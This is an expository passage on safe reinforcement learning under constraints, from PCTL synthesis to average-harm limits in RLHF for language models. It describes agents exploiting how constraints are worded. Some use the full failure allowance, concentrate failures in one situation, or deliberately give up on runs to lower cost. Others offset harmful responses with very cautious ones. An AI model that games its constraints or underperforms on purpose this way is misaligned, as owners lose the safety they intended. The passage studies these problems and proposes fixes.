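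An owner can remove the difference by storing the draw in the state or by judging the agent only on its recorded history. With a deadline and the full history in the state, the rule is then linear. For every history $h$, it requires

$$\Pr(h\text{ occurs and the agent recovers})\ge0.9\,\Pr(h\text{ occurs}).$$

The price is one constraint per history.

This no longer works if the rule has to hold in only some of the runs. Suppose every run has either an electrical or a mechanical fault, with equal probability, and in at least half of all runs the fault must be of a kind that the agent recovers from with probability at least 0.9. An agent that repairs only electrical faults complies, and so does one that repairs only mechanical faults. The stationary policy that matches their even mixture recovers from each kind with probability 0.5, so none of its runs count toward the required half. As with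 the depots, the agent must handle one of the cases reliably.

Computer scientists write such rules in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), a branching-time logic, which treats each moment as having many possible futures. In PCTL, one probability requirement can contain another. For logics slightly richer than PCTL, no algorithm can always decide whether a suitable history-dependent policy exists.

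*Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems* (Ohlmann, Hamel-de le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives an algorithm for a fragment of PCTL called continuing PCTL. The fragment's basic requirement is that, with at least a given probability, a condition continues to hold either forever or until a second condition holds as well. Conditions can themselves be requirements of this kind, and they can be joined with "and". The fragment excludes "or" and "at the next step".

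One of their examples shows why an agent can't simply minimise the overall danger. The rule is that, with probability at least 7/12 (about 58%), the agent must always stay where its chance of avoiding danger is at least 7/12. It has two routes:

- The first avoids danger with probability 3/4. But half of the runs pass through a place where the chance of avoiding danger is only 1/2, so only half of them comply.
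- The second avoids danger with probability 2/3. A third of the runs go to a place where danger is certain, and the rest are completely safe, so two thirds comply.

Only the second route satisfies the rule, although it is more dangerous overall.

Their method adds promises to the state, much as McMahan's adds demands. For each part of the rule, the state stores whether the agent promises that it holds and, where relevant, with what probability. When the agent acts, it also chooses promises for every possible next state. While a condition must continue, the probability promised now can be at most the average of those promised next. This inequality is linear in the action probabilities once the promises are fixed. But a promised probability can be any number between 0 and 1, so the enlarged MDP has infinitely many states, and the planner can't list them one by one in a linear program.

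The algorithm therefore builds up sets of promises that the agent can keep. Every policy it returns satisfies the rule, and the algorithm is guaranteed to find one if some policy could satisfy the rule with every required probability slightly higher. The published tests are small. In a 7-by-7 grid with slippery ground, the robot took a corridor with a higher average risk of reaching an unsafe edge, because that made it less likely to enter places where the risk was high. In a slightly larger grid, the trade-off curve was non-convex, so a linear program over averages would have included combinations that no policy achieves.

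### What the agent could do

An agent can meet the requirement "always be *able* to return to the start" without ever returning. Skalse and Abate call such tasks modal, because they concern what is possible rather than what happens. They study these tasks partly because simulators are imperfect. An agent trained to avoid places from which it could quickly reach danger may be safer in the real world than one trained only to avoid the danger.

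In a known environment, the requirement that an agent always be able to return to its starting point is linear. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner can go down a step but not back up. The planner searches backwards from the starting point to find every state from which the robot can return, and forbids the others with an ordinary avoidance constraint. For "always be able to recover with probability at least 0.9", the planner calculates the highest probability of recovery that any policy can achieve from each state, and forbids the states where it is below 0.9. These maxima are fixed numbers, whereas the probability that the agent *will* recover depends on the policy the planner is still choosing. Requiring only that the agent be able to recover is weaker, but may be enough if a separate recovery policy can take over.

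But the constraint depends on the environment. If the owner installs a ramp, the states below the step become acceptable, and the planner must recalculate the list. Skalse and Abate prove the corresponding result for rewards. In any one environment, some ordinary reward ranks all policies the same way the modal task does, but if the task really depends on what is possible, no single reward does so in every environment.

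They think the first half of this result has little practical use because someone would have to work out by hand which states allow a return. A planner with a model can find those states automatically, so the objection applies mainly to agents that learn in unknown environments. A robot that doesn't know about the step may go down it before discovering that it can't return.

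## How do agents behave when a safety constraint holds only on average?

A linear constraint that limits accidents to 1% of runs restricts only their overall frequency. If accidents come with extra reward, the policy that maximises reward has an accident in exactly 1% of runs, where accidents bring the most reward, even though the owner may have hoped for fewer.

### The limit becomes the target

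Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that if every policy that is optimal without the constraint violates it, then every policy that is optimal under the constraint reaches the constraint's limit exactly.

A policy that is optimal under the constraint uses the whole allowance, unless it would also be optimal without the constraint. To see why, suppose a policy leaves part of the allowance unused and another policy, which may exceed the limit, earns more. An agent can follow the second policy with a small probability and the first otherwise. Reward and cost are both linear in that probability, so the mixture earns more than the first policy and, if the probability is small enough, still meets the limit. The first policy is therefore not optimal under the constraint.

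In the machine example, "always careful" uses none of the 0.5 degraded visits allowed. Following "always fast" with probability 0.33 uses all of them and raises the value from 10 to 12.28.

If a delivery van can save one second by taking a corner dangerously, the best policy takes it that way as often as the limit allows, even if the time saved isn't worth the extra harm. An owner should therefore set the limit at the level of harm they would accept, rather than expect the agent to stay well below it. Any safety margin also has to be built into the limit, because a policy whose estimated harm equals the limit will exceed it about half the time if the estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low.

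Fan and colleagues treat expected cost below the limit as a fault in training. Their method lowers expected cost when it is over the limit and raises it when it is under. On a robot navigation benchmark, the method earned more reward and stayed closer to the limit than the methods they compared it with. Their theorem applies to the full set of stationary policies, so a neural network that can't represent the best one may still end up below the limit.

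### How much the agent randomises

The best policy often has to randomise to use its full allowance, but it needs to do so in only a few states. Some optimal solution of a linear program lies at a corner of the feasible set, where the number of positive variables is at most the number of constraints, not counting non-negativity constraints. If the agent visits $V$ states, only their $V$ flow equations matter, because those of unvisited states reduce to $0=0$. With $K$ safety constraints, at most $V+K$ entries of the occupancy measure are positive. Each visited state needs at least one positive entry, which leaves at most $K$ extra actions across the whole policy.

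A robot with 10,000 states and three constraints therefore needs to randomise in at most three states. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (Feinberg and Shwartz, 1996) proves the same bound for countably many states.

The geometry also explains why an agent that randomises only once, at the start, needs at most $K+1$ deterministic policies. Cutting the polytope with $K$ planes creates new corners, each on a face of the original polytope, and that face has at most $K$ dimensions. Any point on such a face is a weighted average of at most $K+1$ of the face's corners, which correspond to deterministic policies.

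### Why a fixed penalty can't replace the limit

A designer might prefer to penalize the operator for each degraded visit. In the machine example, all policies tie at a penalty of about 4.56, so the operator has no reason to choose the one with 0.5 degraded visits. The operator should always run fast under any lower penalty and always run carefully under any higher one. Raising the penalty from 4.5 to 4.6 therefore cuts the number of degraded visits from 1.53 to 0.

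Many methods adjust the penalty during training, raising it when the estimated cost exceeds the limit and lowering it otherwise. If the operator switched to the best policy after every adjustment, it would alternate between always fast and always careful. The average over training could be close to 0.5, but a designer who saved the last policy would get one that is either always fast or always careful. Neural networks learn in small steps, which makes these swings smaller but may not eliminate them.

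The survey *Physical AI* (2026) compares adjustable penalties with Constrained Policy Optimization, a method that limits the size of each update and is designed to stay near the constraint. In Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, the penalty methods stayed within the limits more consistently. Neither approach guarantees that an individual run is safe.

### Giving up on purpose

An agent that only has to succeed in some runs may deliberately fail in the others. Schmid and colleagues tested a delivery robot that had to succeed with probability 0.6. It gave up on some deliveries because staying near the start was the easiest way to fail.

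In the smallest example, an agent makes one decision. Doing nothing carries no penalty and always fails, while trying carries a penalty of 1 and succeeds half the time. If the required probability of success is 0.25, the policy with the lowest expected penalty tries only half the time. The agent could succeed twice as often by always trying, but that would double its expected penalty.

Schmid and colleagues change the objective so that a failed run saves nothing. They give each run a weight $a$ between 0 and 1 and solve

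$$\min\ \mathbb{E}[a\,C]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}[a\,\mathbf{1}_{\text{safe}}]\ge\alpha,$$

where $C$ is the run's cost, $\mathbf{1}_{\text{safe}}$ is 1 for a successful run and 0 for any other, and $\alpha$ is the required probability of success. The planner chooses the weights along with the policy. Failed runs get a weight of 0, so giving up no longer lowers the cost. Some expensive successes may get a weight of 0 as well. If every success had to count, the agent could lower its cost by deliberately wrecking a run that had become expensive.

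In the one-decision example, always trying and counting half of the successes gives a weighted cost of 0.25, the same as trying half the time and counting every success. A second optimisation breaks such ties in favour of the safest policy, which always tries.

The state already stores the cost so far and whether the run is still safe. To solve the new problem, the planner adds a final step at which the agent decides whether the run counts. The weighted cost and weighted success are fixed numbers at that step, so the result is an ordinary constrained MDP. In the experiments, tracking the cost multiplied the number of states by 225, to more than 560,000, but solving the problem for each penalty took less than two minutes.

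In the delivery example, successful runs used about 10% less energy under the new objective. The table gives the average energy per run in four other layouts, again with a required probability of 0.6.

| Layout | Successful runs, standard objective | Successful runs, new objective | Failed runs, standard objective | Failed runs, new objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 16.38 | 16.23 | 0.96 | 6.85 |
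| Narrow gap | 16.23 | 14.31 | 0.68 | 6.75 |
| Zigzag | 13.30 | 12.63 | 0.72 | 6.83 |
| Scattered obstacles | 9.21 | 7.04 | 0.73 | 4.10 |

Under the standard objective, the robot hardly moved in failed runs and so used almost no energy, whereas under the new one it failed while attempting risky shortcuts. Schmid and colleagues argue that people expect the latter from a risk-aware controller, and that a crashed vehicle's energy use is irrelevant. They accept trading safety for performance when a violation is reversible, as when a building is a few degrees too warm.

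The new objective isn't always an improvement, though. The experiments count a robot that stays at the start and a robot that hits an obstacle as the same kind of failure. An owner who loses only a delivery when the robot stays at the start, but loses the robot when it hits an obstacle, might prefer the policy that keeps it at the start. Separate limits on missed deliveries and collisions would express that preference, and both limits are linear.

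### Where the failures fall

Suppose a system faces 100 equally likely starting situations, and the owner limits the overall probability of failure to 1%. The system can meet this limit by failing 1% of the time in every situation, or by failing every time in one situation and never in the other 99.

The best policy may well concentrate the allowed failures in one situation. Suppose that, within each situation, the extra reward is proportional to the probability of failure. The agent then does best to use the allowance where a failure brings the most extra reward. If a failure brings 1 unit of extra reward in each of 99 situations and 1.01 units in the hundredth, the whole allowance goes to the hundredth. Spreading it evenly is optimal only if a failure brings the same extra reward in every situation.

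The constraint protects rare situations even less. If a situation arises in one run in 1,000, an agent that fails every time it arises uses only a tenth of the 1% allowance.

The guarantee also depends on how often each situation arises. If the situation in which the system always fails becomes ten times as common after deployment, the overall failure rate rises to 10%. A 1% limit on the failure rate in each situation would still hold.

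### A plan that looks wrong halfway through

A limit on an average can also make the right decision in one situation depend on events in another. Haviv (1996), in *On constrained Markov decision processes*, showed that the only optimal policy may then look wrong partway through a run. Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, explain Haviv's example in full.

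A system may spend at most 12.5% of its time in bad states, on average over all runs. It enters one of two branches with equal probability. In the first, it earns nothing, has no choices and spends 20% of its time in bad states. In the second, action $a$ earns 10 per step, while action $b$ earns 20 per step but leads to bad states 10% of the time. Choosing $b$ would give an overall average of

$$0.5\times20\%+0.5\times10\%=15\%,$$

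so the system has to choose $a$, which keeps the overall average within the limit.

But once the system is in the second branch, the first can no longer happen, and 10% is below the limit of 12.5%. A planner starting there would choose $b$ and earn twice as much. This conflicts with Bellman's principle, the basis of dynamic programming, which holds that the rest of an optimal plan is optimal from every state the plan reaches.

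Chong and colleagues show that the plan remains optimal if the planner updates the limit. The first branch uses 10 of the 12.5 percentage points, leaving 2.5. Because the second branch occurs only half the time, its limit becomes 5%. They don't find this fully satisfying, because the limit in one branch still depends on events that can no longer occur.

The same arithmetic can loosen a limit absurdly. In another of their examples, a person wants to be broke at most 30% of the time on average. People who don't win the lottery can keep the figure at 20% by not buying a yacht. If the chance of winning is one in 1,000, the updated limit for a winner is

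$$\frac{0.3-0.999\times0.2}{0.001}=100.2,$$

or more than 10,000% of the time. A winner can squander everything and be broke forever without breaking the limit.

Haviv proposes imposing the limit on every run instead of on the average. No policy can then comply in Haviv's example, because half of the runs spend 20% of their time in bad states whatever the system does. Chong and colleagues instead set a separate limit for each branch that a decision can affect, and none for the first branch. The system can then choose $b$, and the plan looks right at every point, but the overall average is 15%, which breaks the owner's original limit.

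Chang (2023), in *Approximate Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming with Uniform Feasibility and Optimality*, restores a recursive equation like Bellman's by requiring a deterministic policy to meet the constraint from every state. This works only if such a policy exists, and none does if there is even one state from which failure is too likely whatever the policy.

For the 100 starting situations, separate limits are easy to write. For each situation $i$, they require

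$$\Pr(i\text{ and failure})\le0.01\,\Pr(i).$$

Setting a separate limit for each situation requires 100 linear constraints instead of one and can greatly reduce the reward. Suppose a failure earns 50 in one situation and 1 in each of the others. Under the overall limit, the agent gains an average of 0.5 per run by always failing in the first situation. Under separate limits, it gains about 0.015.

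### Language models under an average-harm limit

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give responses that people prefer. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) added a constraint on harm. They trained one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, with harmful responses scoring above zero and harmless ones below. Their first formulation required every response to every prompt to have a harm score of at most zero. They thought this would be hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average harm score instead and enforced the limit with an adjustable penalty.

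Because scores can be far below zero, very cautious responses can offset harmful ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this "safety compensation". In their example, one response scores −10 and another scores 5, so the average of −2.5 meets the limit even though the second response is harmful. In one experiment, they started from a model whose average was already within the limit but whose responses were unsafe nearly half the time. Further training under the average limit didn't make it safer.

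Their method, RePO, replaces each harm score $C$ with $\max(C,0)$, so a safe response counts as zero however cautious it is. The requirement becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(C,0)]\le0,$$

which holds only if the probability of a harmful response is zero. This is still a linear constraint on the occupancy measure. It works like a "never go there" rule, because no weight is negative and the allowance is zero.

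The table compares the methods on two small models. The harm model used in training produced the second and third columns, and GPT-4 produced the fourth.

| Model and method | Average harm score | Safe responses, harm model | Safe responses, GPT-4 | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% | −0.71 |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% | +1.01 |
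| Llama3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% | −1.20 |
| Llama3.2-3B, RePO | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% | +0.16 |

The third row shows compensation directly, since the average is well within the limit even though 23% of the responses are harmful. The comparison is weaker evidence that averaging caused the whole difference between the methods, because Safe RLHF left much of its allowance unused, so the models were not at the exact optimum the theory describes.

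*Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) gives each training example its own constraint and penalty. Its safety experiment sets a minimum refusal probability for every harmful prompt and a maximum for every harmless one. A 7-billion-parameter model must meet these limits while staying as close as possible to a helpful but unsafe reference model.

The model trained with separate constraints had an average constraint loss of 0.09 over the worst 5% of test examples, compared with 0.31 under an average limit. It refused every unsafe test prompt, and its win rate on a helpfulness test fell by 5%. Reaching the same refusal rate with an average limit reduced the win rate by 9%.

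A single penalty is too strong for easy examples and too weak for hard ones. In a second task, ranking search results, Hounie and colleagues tried tightening the average limit and raising a fixed penalty, but neither removed the largest violations.

Separate limits can be too strict if some examples are mislabelled or conflict with the main task, so Hounie and colleagues also tested a version that lets the model exceed each limit, with a penalty that grows with the square of the excess. Lowering the penalty brought the model closer to the helpful reference, but the share of harmless responses on another safety test fell from 96% with strict limits to 77% and then 60%.

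*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares the whole distribution of a model's harm scores with that of a reference model. Ideally, every percentile would be at least as low as the reference's, but the training constraint is looser. It adds up the improvements across percentiles, ignores percentiles that get worse, and requires the total to reach a minimum. A model that lowered 99% of the scores by 1 and raised the worst 1% by 100 would get a total of 0.99, even though its average harm would rise. Putting more weight on the highest percentiles reduces this problem. In the paper's experiments, the method produced less harmful responses than Safe RLHF and was about as helpful.

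*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF has no formal guarantee of meeting even its average limit, and provides one that holds with high probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) also starts from the average limit, but it leaves the model's weights unchanged and balances helpfulness against harm while the model generates text.

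Two other approaches prevent safe behavior from offsetting harmful behavior. *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) stores the remaining harm budget in the state as the model writes. It assumes that no step has a negative cost, so later safe steps can't restore the budget. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) scores each response separately and gives zero reward to any response with a severe violation, however helpful it is. A safe response to one prompt therefore can't offset a harmful response to another.

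Safety constraints that hold only on average are a particular problem for language models because users choose the prompts. If a model fails on 1% of test prompts, someone who wants harmful answers can send it only those.

### When an average is the right limit

An average limit makes the mathematics much easier. Under mild conditions, constrained MDPs have strong duality, which means that solving the penalised problem with the right penalty gives the best value under the limit. At a penalty of 4.56, every policy for the machine has a value of 10 after the penalty. Adding back the penalty on the permitted 0.5 visits gives $10+4.56\times0.5=12.28$, the best value under the limit. A training method therefore has to find only one penalty per limit.

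Peng and colleagues warn that strong duality is likely to fail for strict constraints. The usual condition for strong duality is that some policy has harm below the limit, which is impossible when the limit is zero. Language model training adds another obstacle because it usually penalises divergence from a reference model. Under any finite penalty on harm, the best policy then keeps some probability on every response the reference model might give, including harmful ones. RePO keeps raising the penalty on harm while harmful responses remain, up to a maximum, instead of searching for a single right penalty.

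An average failure rate is also easier to check than the failure rate on each prompt. Ten thousand test responses are enough to estimate an overall failure rate of 1% fairly precisely. But if those responses are spread over 1,000 prompts, each prompt gets only ten, and a prompt with a 10% failure rate would show no failures 35% of the time.

For some harms, the owner cares about the average itself. Suppose two power plants each emit 10 tonnes of carbon dioxide and must halve their total. Each tonne costs 1 to avoid at the first plant and 5 at the second. The cheapest way to meet a limit on the average is to cut all 10 tonnes at the first plant, which costs 10. Limiting each plant to 5 tonnes would cost 30 and help the climate no more, because a tonne does the same damage wherever it comes from. If the gas were toxic, the cheaper solution would leave all the remaining pollution with the second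 plant's neighbours.
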